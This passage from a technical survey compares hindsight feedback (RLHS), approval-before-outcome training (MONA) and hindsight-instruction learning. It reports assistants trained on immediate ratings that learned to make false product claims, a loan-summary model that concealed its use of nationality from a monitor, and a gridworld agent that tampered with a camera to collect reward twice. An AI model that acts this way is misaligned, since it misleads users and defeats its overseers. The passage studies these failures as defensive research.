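The theorem applies the same argument to two single episodes. Let $D$ be the difference between their full returns, and let $\beta$ set how sharply the evaluator responds to differences. An evaluator who has seen $N$ steps then prefers the first episode with a probability between $\sigma(\beta(D-\varepsilon_N))$ and $\sigma(\beta(D+\varepsilon_N))$. (The printed formula has the returns up to the end of the conversation in place of the full returns, but the conclusion that Liang and colleagues draw from it requires the full ones.) With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward range of 1, $D=1$ and $\beta=1$,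 an ideal evaluator would prefer the better episode 73% of the time. The theorem gives these ranges:

| Steps of hindsight | $\varepsilon_N$ | Probability of preferring the better episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0% to 100% |
| 10 | 3.14 | 11% to 98% |
| 20 | 1.09 | 48% to 89% |
| 50 | 0.046 | 72% to 74% |

With ten steps of hindsight, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the evaluator prefers the better episode more often than not. With 50 steps, the evaluator's choices are nearly ideal. The evaluator needs more hindsight if later rewards matter more. With $\gamma=0.99$, it takes about 760 steps to reduce $\varepsilon_N$ to 0.046.

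### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem bounds only the damage from cutting off later rewards. The simulated shop has no later rewards, because the score depends entirely on one purchase. Once the customer knows whether the product is suitable and how its price compares with the alternatives, further hindsight adds nothing. The theorem would matter more for advice with lasting effects, such as which degree to choose.

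Liang and colleagues describe ordinary RLHF as the case $N=0$. But an evaluator with $N=0$ counts no rewards after the conversation. At the checkout, neither the buyer of B nor the buyer of C has received anything yet, so this evaluator would choose between the two conversations at random. The misled shopper does think about the future, but prefers the false claim because they have a wrong belief about what will happen. The theorem doesn't include that belief, so it can't show how much worse a misled evaluator is than one who has seen the outcome.

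It also has no term for errors in the world model, because it treats everything the evaluator sees as real. Suppose that simulated events diverge from real ones with probability at most 1% at each step. By step $t$ they differ with probability at most $t$%, so with a reward range of 1, the average reward at that step can be off by up to $0.01t$. For $\gamma=0.9$, these errors add up to at most 0.27 for one assistant after ten steps and 0.87 after 50. A comparison of two assistants can be off by twice as much.

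| Steps of hindsight | Largest error from the cut-off | Largest error from the world model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.14 | 0.54 | 3.68 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.74 | 1.79 |

Looking further ahead still helps in this example, but after 50 steps almost all of the remaining error comes from the simulation, and the theorem does not show this.

The history of the paper may explain the mismatch. The abstract of an early workshop version presents the analysis as support for simply delaying human feedback. The lemma fits that claim well, since an evaluator who waits sees real outcomes. The claim about simulated outcomes appears in the January 2025 version, which still defines utility as an infinite sum. In a later revision, Liang and colleagues define expected utility over a limited number of steps and add the definition of hindsight value in terms of a world model. The lemma, now in an appendix,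 still refers to cutting off the expected utility, which makes sense only with the earlier definition, because a sum that already stops after $N$ steps has no remainder to bound.

The paper appeared in 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Liang and colleagues repeat in the abstract that the result holds even if the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. This claim must depend on the definition of hindsight value, since a world model appears in neither the lemma nor the theorem.

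### Does simulation remove the incentive to mislead?

The definition supports part of the claim. If the user would act the same way after either of two answers, the answers have equal hindsight values, because the world model does not take the conversation as input. Their foresight values can differ widely, since one answer may leave the user far more optimistic. An assistant trained on hindsight values therefore gains nothing from a false claim whose only effect is to raise expectations. This holds even if the world model is inaccurate.

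But the user's actions must still depend on the conversation, because advice that couldn't change anyone's decisions would be useless. The assistant can therefore raise the hindsight value by steering users towards whatever the world model rates highly, including with false claims. Suppose the world model wrongly gives Television C a 90% chance of playing 3D films. The false claim then has a hindsight value of $0.9-0.1=0.8$, while the honest answer has a value of $0.9\times0.65+0.1\times1\approx0.68$. The false claim has the higher hindsight value whenever this probability is above about 85%.

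Liang and colleagues argue that an assistant has no incentive to manipulate the world model's errors, because they don't depend on its output. That is true, but training can still favour answers that exploit an error, even if the assistant doesn't know the error exists. If the world model keeps simulating good outcomes for sales of C, training will make answers that lead to those sales more common.

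Even with a perfect world model, simulating outcomes doesn't reward honesty as such. If a shopper cares only about 3D films and price and will buy B anyway, a false remark about B's picture quality doesn't affect the score, but it might please the evaluator. In RLHS, the evaluator sees the conversation as well as the outcome, and the simulated customer must say which shop's service was more satisfactory. The label therefore only approximates the hindsight value, and a friendly manner could still affect it.

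The argument also depends on training not changing the world model. If the same network gave the advice and predicted the outcomes, training it to give advice could also shift its predictions in the assistant's favour, even though the prompt left out the conversation. Using a fixed copy of the network to predict the outcomes would avoid this.

### Results with simulated customers

In the published version, Liang and colleagues test RLHS in three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting has ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and each option has a price and eight features. A feature can be present, absent or unspecified, so there are $3^8=6{,}561$ possible descriptions per category. Liang and colleagues report substantially better alignment with RLHS than with ordinary RLHF across these settings.

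The detailed figures here come from the shop. For each assistant, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons, trained on 10,000 of them, and tested the result on 1,200 new scenarios. No human labelled any of the training data. The two main training methods were *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which follows the usual three steps of RLHF, and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the assistant on the recorded comparisons without a separate reward model.

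The table shows the averages for Llama-2-7B. Utility follows the scoring rule from the television example, except that any suitable product scores 1 if the customer doesn't care about price. Liang and colleagues rescaled the customers' one-to-five-star ratings to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
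| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A rating of 0.97 corresponds to 4.9 stars, but at least 71% of the customers must have bought a product that lacked the feature they needed, because that is the only outcome with negative utility. An assistant that talked every customer out of buying would have had a utility of 0. During training with immediate feedback, the ratings rose steadily while the utility fell.

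Under the rating instructions, the simulated customers were to give five stars only to clear, accurate and highly helpful information, and one star to misleading information. This required them to judge accuracy, which they had no way to check when they gave the rating.

PPO did significantly worse than DPO with immediate feedback. This fits the idea that optimising a flawed reward more effectively does more damage, although the two methods differ in other ways. With hindsight feedback, the methods performed about equally well. Oracle hindsight improved utility by only another 0.05 or 0.06, so most of the benefit in this shop came from learning about the purchased product.

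A utility of 0.18 is better than it may look, because some customers ask for a feature that no product has, so even a perfect assistant couldn't reach 1. In one scenario, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but all three sets had 4K. The assistant trained with immediate feedback claimed that two of them had 8K, and the customer bought one. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that none of them did, and the customer bought nothing, for a score of 0. In the conversation about 3D films, which also comes from these tests, the assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that 3D capability was not specified for C and recommended B.

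The effects extended beyond shopping. After training only on shop conversations, Llama-3-8B took HaluEval, a test in which a model has to decide whether a given text contains made-up information. Its accuracy was:

| Type of text | Before training | Immediate feedback | RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| Summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |

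Immediate feedback lowered accuracy by up to seven percentage points, while RLHS raised it by one to four. On TruthfulQA, where a model must assign a higher probability to a true answer than to a false one, RLHS also raised the original model's score and immediate feedback lowered it. Both tests measure whether a model can recognise false statements, not whether it makes them to customers.

### How good the world model has to be

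To test how much the results depend on the world model, Liang and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-70B with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, which simulates outcomes less accurately. With PPO, utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the −0.71 obtained with immediate feedback. The reported uncertainties are 0.041 and 0.025, so the difference between the two world models could be due to chance.

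This is encouraging because developers wouldn't always need a world model that is better than the assistant. But the result covers only two models and a very simple kind of outcome, whether a product has a certain feature. A model that can predict this may still be poor at predicting whether an online course will lead to a job. The experiment also didn't test a world model with a systematic bias, such as one that assumes unspecified features are present. Such a bias would matter more than random errors because an assistant can exploit it repeatedly.

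It is also somewhat unclear how much of the main result depends on simulation. In the January 2025 version, Liang and colleagues write that the system gives the evaluator ground-truth information about the outcome. In the later revision, they write that the world model simulates the outcome, but they report the same scores for partial hindsight. If the outcomes were ground truth, those scores measure the benefit of hindsight with a perfect world model, and only the experiment with the smaller model tests an imperfect one.

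Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to improve as world models do, which is plausible for outcomes that a better model can predict. But a more capable assistant would probably also be better at finding the world model's remaining errors, and their experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

### A study with 200 people

Because language models had produced all the training labels, Liang and colleagues checked whether people would choose similarly. They showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 participants. In all ten, the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer, whose purchases matched the participants' 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is a good result, but it would happen about 6% of the time if the true rate of agreement were 75%.

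The main study had 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used an assistant trained with immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Participants saw a list of products and a set requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature and the price, and received answers the assistant had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from one to five. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while the others learned nothing new. Afterward, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate measures how often they regretted their decision.

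| Average | Trained with immediate feedback | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At the checkout, before the outcome, the two groups were almost equally satisfied. After the outcome, the average rating fell by more than a point for the assistant trained with immediate feedback and hardly changed for the RLHS assistant. People's first ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the RLHS assistant, but not for the other.

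The first row also differs from the simulations, in which training with immediate feedback led to much higher ratings. These participants rated the assistant that misled them more often no higher than the other. They didn't notice the problem, so their ratings are useless for choosing between the assistants. The result is weaker evidence that human ratings would push an assistant towards false claims. The comparison is only rough because the study used a different model from the one in the table of simulation results.

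Liang and colleagues report a $p$-value of $4\times10^{-8}$ for the difference in utility. A standard test that treats the 200 participants as independent gives the same value. But the answers were scripted, so people who asked the same assistant about the same product and feature read the same text. The study therefore compares ten pairs of scripts, and a few unusually bad ones could have had a large effect. Even if RLHS had won in all ten scenarios, a simple test based on the number of wins would give a $p$-value of about 0.001, and Liang and colleagues report that it won in most of them. They also found false information in 80% of the scenarios (eight of ten) with the assistant trained on immediate feedback and in none with the RLHS assistant, which makes it unlikely that the overall result was due to chance.

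The participants saw true outcomes, not simulated ones, and no model was trained on their ratings. The study shows that an assistant trained on simulated customers' hindsight can serve real people better in these scenarios. It doesn't test whether people give better labels after seeing simulated outcomes, which is how RLHS would use human feedback during training.

Every scenario also had a requirement that someone could check against a table, and the purchases were hypothetical. Real buyers may want several things at once, or change their minds after using a product. Liang and colleagues point out that users can value the same outcome differently, and suggest adding models of individual users to the simulation. For a medical treatment or a career decision, there may be no table to check, and the world model would have to predict both what will happen and how much the person will mind.

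## The case for approving actions before their outcomes

RLHS assumes that people judge advice better once they have seen its results. For AI systems far more capable than their overseers, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead recommend judging actions before their outcomes are known. In their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), an overseer scores each action by its expected usefulness, and later events don't change the score. The score arrives at once and applies to a single action, so delay and credit assignment are no longer problems, but the quality of the feedback depends on how well the overseer predicts an action's usefulness.

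Their concern is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. The false claim about Television C is a single-step case, because one bad answer is enough to earn the good rating. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that succeed only together. For example, an assistant might first persuade a shopper that 3D films aren't worth having and then recommend any cheap set. Suppose the two steps score as follows:

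| First answer | Score for the first answer | Score for the later recommendation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the shopper needs | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Talks the shopper out of 3D films | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the sums and chooses the second answer, while MONA compares only 0.3 and 0.2 and chooses the first. The overseer doesn't have to recognize what the plan is for, as long as its first step doesn't look especially useful.

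### The objective and the missing incentive

At step $i$, an ordinary learner looks for the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{j=i+1}^{H}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Bigr],$$

while MONA maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action improves later prospects. The approval replaces the sum of future rewards. It can come from a person, a trained model or a lengthy research project, but it must not use the observed consequences of the action.

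Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to prepare a later hack. They draw a graph with arrows from each action to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action through that quantity to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. In MONA, they end at the current step. The agent can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

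The proof is about what training rewards, so it doesn't establish what the agent will do. An action that scores well now may happen to make a hack possible, and the agent can then exploit it one step later. Farquhar and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that stumbling on a hack this way is much less dangerous than searching for one.

### What the agent gives up

Two further theorems relate MONA's performance to the approval it receives. If the approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

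The example with two openings, from the discussion of recorded data, illustrates both. Recommending a television immediately scores 0.6. Asking about needs first scores 0.7 with the best follow-up, but averages only 0.3 with the old assistant's follow-up. An overseer who expects the old assistant's follow-up therefore approves the immediate recommendation. Its score of 0.6 is higher than the old assistant's average of 0.45, but lower than the 0.7 that would have been achieved if the overseer had better foresight.

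In the first theorem, "optimal" means optimal for the measured reward, including any reward gained by hacking. An overseer who forecast that reward perfectly would therefore approve the first step of every hack that increased it. MONA is safe only if the overseer forecasts what people actually want or fails to foresee the hack. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in which an overseer consults a prediction market, whose traders might notice a hidden trick and forecast a high reward without telling anyone why.

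MONA makes an agent safer, but it also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. This limitation matters little where surprising plans are more likely to be harmful than brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

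### Three experiments

In each experiment, both methods received the same scores. The only difference was whether later scores influenced the training of earlier steps.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Training rewarded the model for the share of its own tests that the code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower in training but did better on independent tests. The experiment had ten runs per method. The researchers had instructed the model to program badly so that training had something to improve, and they suspect that this affected what it learned.

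In the second, a model summarised loan applications and then used its summaries to accept or reject them. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the made-up data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$. The MONA model scored about this much. The ordinarily trained model scored higher, although the monitor found almost no mentions of nationality. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

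A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide its reasoning. The researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid them. They think it avoided open mentions even before training.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can instead interfere with a camera and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates in the first two rows below. These rates confirm the published result, but Heath took them from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released and did not repeat the training. The third row is Heath's own follow-up.

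| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

No real overseer could supply the ideal approval, because it came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Heath replaced it with the difference between the predictions of two simple classifiers, one for intended behaviour and one for hacking. The agent never hacked, but it usually failed at the task.

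This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that can't complete the task has little opportunity to hack. Heath raises this possibility and notes that most of the results come from single runs. With longer training, the agent could learn to complete the task, to hack, or both.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a stronger test of MONA's mechanism by starting with an agent that always hacked. Training with MONA still replaced the hacking with the intended behaviour, so this result cannot be explained by the agent never discovering the hack.

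### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a seemingly sensible form of approval that depended on outcomes. After each loan summary, a frozen copy of a model made the decision, and the resulting score served as approval for the summary. The hack returned, and the agent learned to mention nationality in its summaries in a way that influenced the frozen model.

This result bears on Jia and colleagues' method for replacing human step labels, which rates a step by having a fixed policy finish the episode several times and averaging the scores. Their theorem about advantages remains true, but it assumes the final score is the right goal. If the score can be hacked, steps that lead to a hacked score will also get high ratings.

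Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. Approval based on the overseer's forecasts is at the safe end, approval based on simulated outcomes is less safe, and approval based on real outcomes, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning, is the least safe. They give reasons for expecting this order but leave most of it untested.

They count RLHS among the methods that use hindsight and think it addresses a single-step problem that is better solved by helping overseers evaluate individual answers. The loan experiment is only a partial analogy for RLHS, because the agent's summaries influenced the frozen decision maker directly, while an assistant in RLHS can influence the simulated outcome only through what the customer buys.

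### Supervising the process

In a 2022 post for the research organisation Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun made an earlier case for judging steps. They distinguish systems built from steps that people understand and supervise from systems trained end to end on final results. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen many similar telescopes succeed.

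Proponents give two reasons for approving actions before their outcomes are known. First, some tasks have no usable outcomes. For example, a system can't be trained on the results of 30-year forecasts by waiting for them. The second reason is safety. Any outcome measure captures whether things seem good rather than whether they are good. As systems improve, corrupting the measure may become easier than achieving the goal, and training on the measure will then favour corrupting it.

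The approach requires dividing a long task into short steps that make sense on their own, which may not be possible for every task. Developers also face commercial pressure to train the whole system on a metric instead, because doing so almost always improves that metric. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that a system built from understandable steps could reject changes that make it harder to understand. A commenter on the post doubted that the system's owners would keep such a rule if it reduced performance. Another commenter thought scarce human supervision might do more good if people used it to specify outcomes better.

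In MONA's experiments, the ordinary learners also received a score for every step, but still hacked because they were trained on the sum of those scores. Process feedback therefore doesn't prevent multi-step hacking unless the learner also stops pursuing later rewards.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Even an honest outcome measure partly reflects luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles and their outcomes. The students knew they had all the information the decision maker had, so the outcome was no further evidence of how good the reasoning had been. Across five studies, they still rated the thinking or the decision maker more favourably when the outcome was good, an effect called *outcome bias*.

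The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, each of whom rated decisions with different outcomes. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) found the same bias when they repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They showed each person only one kind of outcome, so that nobody could repeat an earlier rating.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to consider an event more predictable after learning that it happened. In a 1975 experiment by Fischhoff, described in *Hindsight bias*, students read about an 1814 conflict between British and Gurkha forces. Four groups each learned of a different supposed outcome, and a fifth learned of none. All the students then estimated how probable they would have considered each outcome beforehand. Those who had learned of an outcome tended to give it a higher probability.

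The evidence for this effect is more mixed than its fame suggests:

- Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. With two groups of equal size, that means an informed person gives the higher probability about 60% of the time.
- Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, replicated one of Fischhoff's 1975 experiments with 890 people. In a second study, with 608 people, they found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations on judgments about the future.
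- FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists that success alongside two failures, one of them from 2025.

How much these biases harm a learner depends on what the label should measure. Suppose one treatment works for 90% of patients and another for 80%. If an evaluator compares one patient on each and prefers whichever treatment worked, the better treatment wins 18% of the comparisons, the worse one wins 8%, and the rest are ties. Many of these labels judge the doctor's choice of treatment unfairly, but a learner that averages them finds the better treatment.

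Averaging doesn't help if evaluators punish bad outcomes more than they reward equally good ones, or blame a doctor for failing to foresee what looks obvious only afterwards. A learner trained on such labels would become too cautious. Asking evaluators how much a patient benefited, instead of how wise the decision was, avoids part of this problem because they don't have to judge what the doctor could have foreseen.

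### How many outcomes outweigh a biased forecast

A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose foresight judgments of an action are always too high by $b$, while hindsight judgments are right on average but vary with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean squared error of the average of $n$ judgments is then

$$\text{foresight: } b^2,\qquad \text{hindsight: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Hindsight is more accurate once $n>\sigma^2/b^2$. For $\sigma=1$ and $b=0.2$, the threshold is 25. Halving the bias to 0.1 raises it to 100.

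These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why luck should be less of a concern for a busy shop than for a hospital that performs a rare operation. The shop serves 26 shoppers in about three hours, though it must wait three weeks for their outcomes. The hospital may need years to see 26 patients.

The calculation also assumes that the luck in different outcomes is independent. If every pair of hindsight judgments has a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because one faulty software update affects many televisions, the hindsight error never falls below $0.05\,\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=1$ this exceeds $b^2=0.04$, so foresight remains more accurate however many buyers report back.

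More seriously, training changes the bias. Training a learner to maximise approval favours actions that the overseer overrates, as in the simulated shop, where ratings rose while customers' true benefit fell, whereas training it on measured outcomes favours actions that corrupt the measurement. Advocates of approval and advocates of hindsight disagree mainly about which error will grow faster.

### Who can foresee and who can measure

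Approval works only if someone can foresee the consequences well enough. The shopper at the checkout can't, but an overseer with the shop's feature table could reject the claim about Television C without waiting for a delivery. Foresight is much harder when the relevant facts don't exist yet, as with advice on which course will lead to a job. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this gives the agent another chance to mislead.

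Hindsight feedback works only if evaluators can observe the outcome and the agent can't tamper with it. The shop example suits RLHS because whether a television plays 3D films is fairly easy to observe and fairly hard to tamper with. But an agent that writes its own tests can tamper with the outcome, and the outcome of a 30-year forecast can't be observed for 30 years. Hindsight labels can also require many more episodes than step labels, as the results on recorded data show.

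An overseer could combine the two by studying past outcomes before approving new actions. If last year's buyers of Television C returned it, this year's overseer should distrust a recommendation of C. Under MONA, an overseer can't score an action by its own consequences, but learning from the consequences of earlier actions reduces $b$ without breaking that rule. The records of those outcomes are safest if they come from before the current assistant was in use, because any trick the assistant used to make its own past outcomes look good will also raise its future approval.

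## Hindsight instructions and states revealed afterwards

An assistant that gets −1 for selling Television C learns only that the conversation went badly. Someone looking back could add that C would have been right for a shopper who just wanted the cheapest set, which turns the failed sale into a correct example for a different request. Facts that were hidden when the assistant acted, such as whether C plays 3D films, can also come to light afterwards. Theorists have studied both kinds of information, and neither requires anyone to give the learner a score.

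### Relabelling a failure

The first idea comes from robotics. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained agents that receive a goal at the start of each episode and a penalty at every step until they reach it. An agent that never reaches its goal gets the same penalties whatever it does, so it learns almost nothing. Their method stores each episode a second time with a goal the agent did reach, such as a box's final position. This is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds.

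In one test, the agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm managed this only for strings of up to 13 bits. With relabelled episodes, it managed 50-bit strings, of which there are about $10^{15}$. Another standard algorithm failed at all three tasks with a simulated robot arm (pushing, sliding and lifting objects), but with relabelling it solved all three almost perfectly.

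When the goal is a state, a program can use the final state as the new goal, so nobody has to supply one. This doesn't work for instructions in words, because the same route through a house could fit "go to the kitchen" or "walk past the sofa", and someone has to choose between them.

### A teacher who names the instruction

Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, give the first regret bounds for learning from such labels. In each round $t$:

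1. The world presents a context $s_t$, such as the layout of a house, and an instruction $x_t$, such as "go to the kitchen".
2. The agent gives a response $y_t$, such as a route.
3. A teacher names an instruction $x'_t$ that fits the response, drawn from the distribution $P(x\mid y_t,s_t)$.
4. The agent earns the hidden reward $P(x_t\mid y_t,s_t)$, the probability that the teacher would describe the response with the original instruction.

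The agent sees $x'_t$, but never the reward or a correct route. A person can describe a route without knowing how the agent moves, whereas demonstrating one may take expertise or special equipment. The regret compares each response with the best one available:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\max_{y}P(x_t\mid y,s_t)-P(x_t\mid y_t,s_t)\Bigr).$$

This reward favours typical ways of following an instruction. A route that ends with fetching a glass of water from the kitchen obeys "go to the kitchen", but it gets little reward for that instruction if the teacher would describe it as fetching water.

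The definition also assumes that the teacher's labels are always correct. If the misled shopper labels the sale of Television C at the checkout, the label will be "find the cheapest set that plays 3D films", and the assistant will learn to make the same sale again. "Hindsight" here means only that the teacher labels the response after seeing it. The outcome may still be unknown, so the label can contain a prediction.

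The learner could turn the labels into ordinary bandit feedback by scoring a round 1 if the teacher repeats the original instruction and 0 otherwise. This score equals the hidden reward on average. But with 2,000 possible instructions, matches would be rare, and the learner would waste the other labels. A label is evidence about how well the response fits every instruction, not just the one the agent was trying to follow.

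### Why many responses make learning slow

Learning can still take a very long time if there are many possible responses. Misra and colleagues prove this with a problem that has $K$ responses and two instructions, A and B, which are equally likely in each round. The teacher describes each response as A or B with equal probability, except for one special response, which gets the label A with probability $\tfrac12+\sqrt{K/T}$. The special response is the best one for A, and any other response is best for B. Every mistake reduces the reward by $\sqrt{K/T}$.

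According to their theorem, for any algorithm there is a choice of special response for which

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ge\frac{\sqrt{KT}}{8}$$

with probability at least $1/(4e)$, or about 9%. The theorem requires at least 22 responses and 434 rounds. The problem also needs $T\ge4K$, because otherwise the probability of the label A would exceed 1.

If a response consists of ten binary steps, $K=1{,}024$. Over a million rounds, the special response gets the label A 53.2% of the time, and the bound is 4,000, which corresponds to a mistake in one round out of eight. With twenty binary steps, $K$ is about a million, so the problem needs at least 4.2 million rounds. With that many rounds, the bound is about 262,000.

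The growth rate is more reliable than these exact figures, because the printed proof leaves a constant factor unspecified in one step and later treats it as 1. Correcting this would reduce the guaranteed regret or its probability, but regret would still grow like $\sqrt{KT}$.

This is also the usual rate for a bandit with $K$ options. Both problems have this rate because the learner finds out nothing about the other responses by trying one, so it has to try them all.

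### Learning from features of the response

To do better, the learner needs some connection between responses. Misra and colleagues assume that the teacher's distribution has *low rank*, which means that

$$P(x\mid y,s)=f^*(x)\cdot g^*(y,s),$$

where $f^*(x)$ and $g^*(y,s)$ are lists of $d$ numbers. For example, $g^*$ could describe a route as 80% about the kitchen and 20% about the bedroom. Suppose the teacher says "go to the kitchen" with probability 0.6 for a pure kitchen route and 0.1 for a pure bedroom route. The probability for the mixed route is then $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.1=0.5$. The learner can use the same two numbers for a route that it has never tried. If that route is 30% about the kitchen and 70% about the bedroom, the probability is 0.25.

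The learner must know $g^*$ in advance and has to find $f^*$. The algorithm, LORIL, does the following in each round:

1. It finds the $\hat f$ that makes the teacher's past labels most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation.
2. For each possible response, it computes $\hat f(x_t)\cdot g^*(y,s_t)$ and adds a bonus for uncertainty.
3. It gives the response with the highest sum and records the teacher's label.

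The bonus is proportional to

$$\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{\ell<t}g_\ell\,g_\ell^\top,$$

where $g$ is the feature list of the response under consideration, $g_\ell$ that of the response in round $\ell$, and $\lambda$ a small constant. Suppose that the agent has tried 100 pure kitchen routes and four pure bedroom routes. Ignoring $\lambda$, the bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$ for another kitchen route and $1/\sqrt4=0.5$ for another bedroom route.

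LORIL's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d\,T\log|\mathcal F|},$$

leaving out other logarithms and the size of the features, where $\mathcal F$ is the class of candidates for $f^*$. The theorem assumes realizability and requires every candidate to give valid probabilities. The number of responses doesn't appear. For $d=10$ and a million rounds, $\sqrt{dT}$ is 3,162, whether there are a thousand responses or a billion.

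The number of instructions doesn't appear in the bound either, but it can still affect the bound by increasing $\log|\mathcal F|$. If $f^*$ has ten free parameters for each of 2,000 instructions, then $\log|\mathcal F|$ is roughly 20,000 and the bound rises to about 447,000. The bound is therefore useful only if the learner can generalise from one instruction to similar ones.

Knowing $g^*$ is a strong assumption. Misra and colleagues suggest taking the features from a pre-trained model, and they describe learning without known features as much harder. The second step also requires searching over all responses, and they leave open how to do this efficiently when there are exponentially many, which is the case that motivates the theory.

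The researchers tested LORIL in two experiments, both with a program as the teacher. In the first, with 2,000 instructions and ten responses, LORIL had 12.3% less regret than the next best method. But $d$ was also ten, so the low-rank assumption hardly restricted the teacher, and the experiment couldn't show whether regret stays low as the number of responses grows. The averages came from three runs. The researchers also chose the best of nine settings for LORIL, but the best of only four for a competitor that explores at random.

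In the second experiment, the agent had to pick one of five images of coloured shapes to match an instruction. The teacher didn't have low rank, and a neural network had learned the features from images beforehand. LORIL had 4.8% less regret than the next best method over five runs. Misra and colleagues point out that neither task was designed to make exploration difficult.

### What a comment can add

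In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) study a more general learner that receives feedback in words and never sees its reward. One of their examples is the combination lock from the discussion of recorded data, where a solution has $L$ steps with $m$ options each and earns a reward only if every step is right. They measure a problem's difficulty by the longest sequence of attempts in which each could still surprise a learner who knows the feedback on the earlier ones.

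| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty, at most of order | $m=10$, $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $m^L$ | 10 billion |
| The position of the first mistake | $mL$ | 100 |
| A correction of the first mistake | $L$ | 10 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

Most of the benefit comes from learning where the first mistake is. To give the last two kinds of feedback, a teacher must know at least part of the solution, but to give a hindsight instruction, they only need to recognise what the agent did.

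The HELiX algorithm keeps every hypothesis about the task that fits the comments so far and acts on the most promising one. It stops exploring once the same action is best under every remaining hypothesis. Its regret grows at most like $T^{3/4}$ times the square root of the difficulty, or like $\sqrt T$ under a further assumption. The learner must be able to work out the reward under each hypothesis and to recognise when a comment contradicts one.

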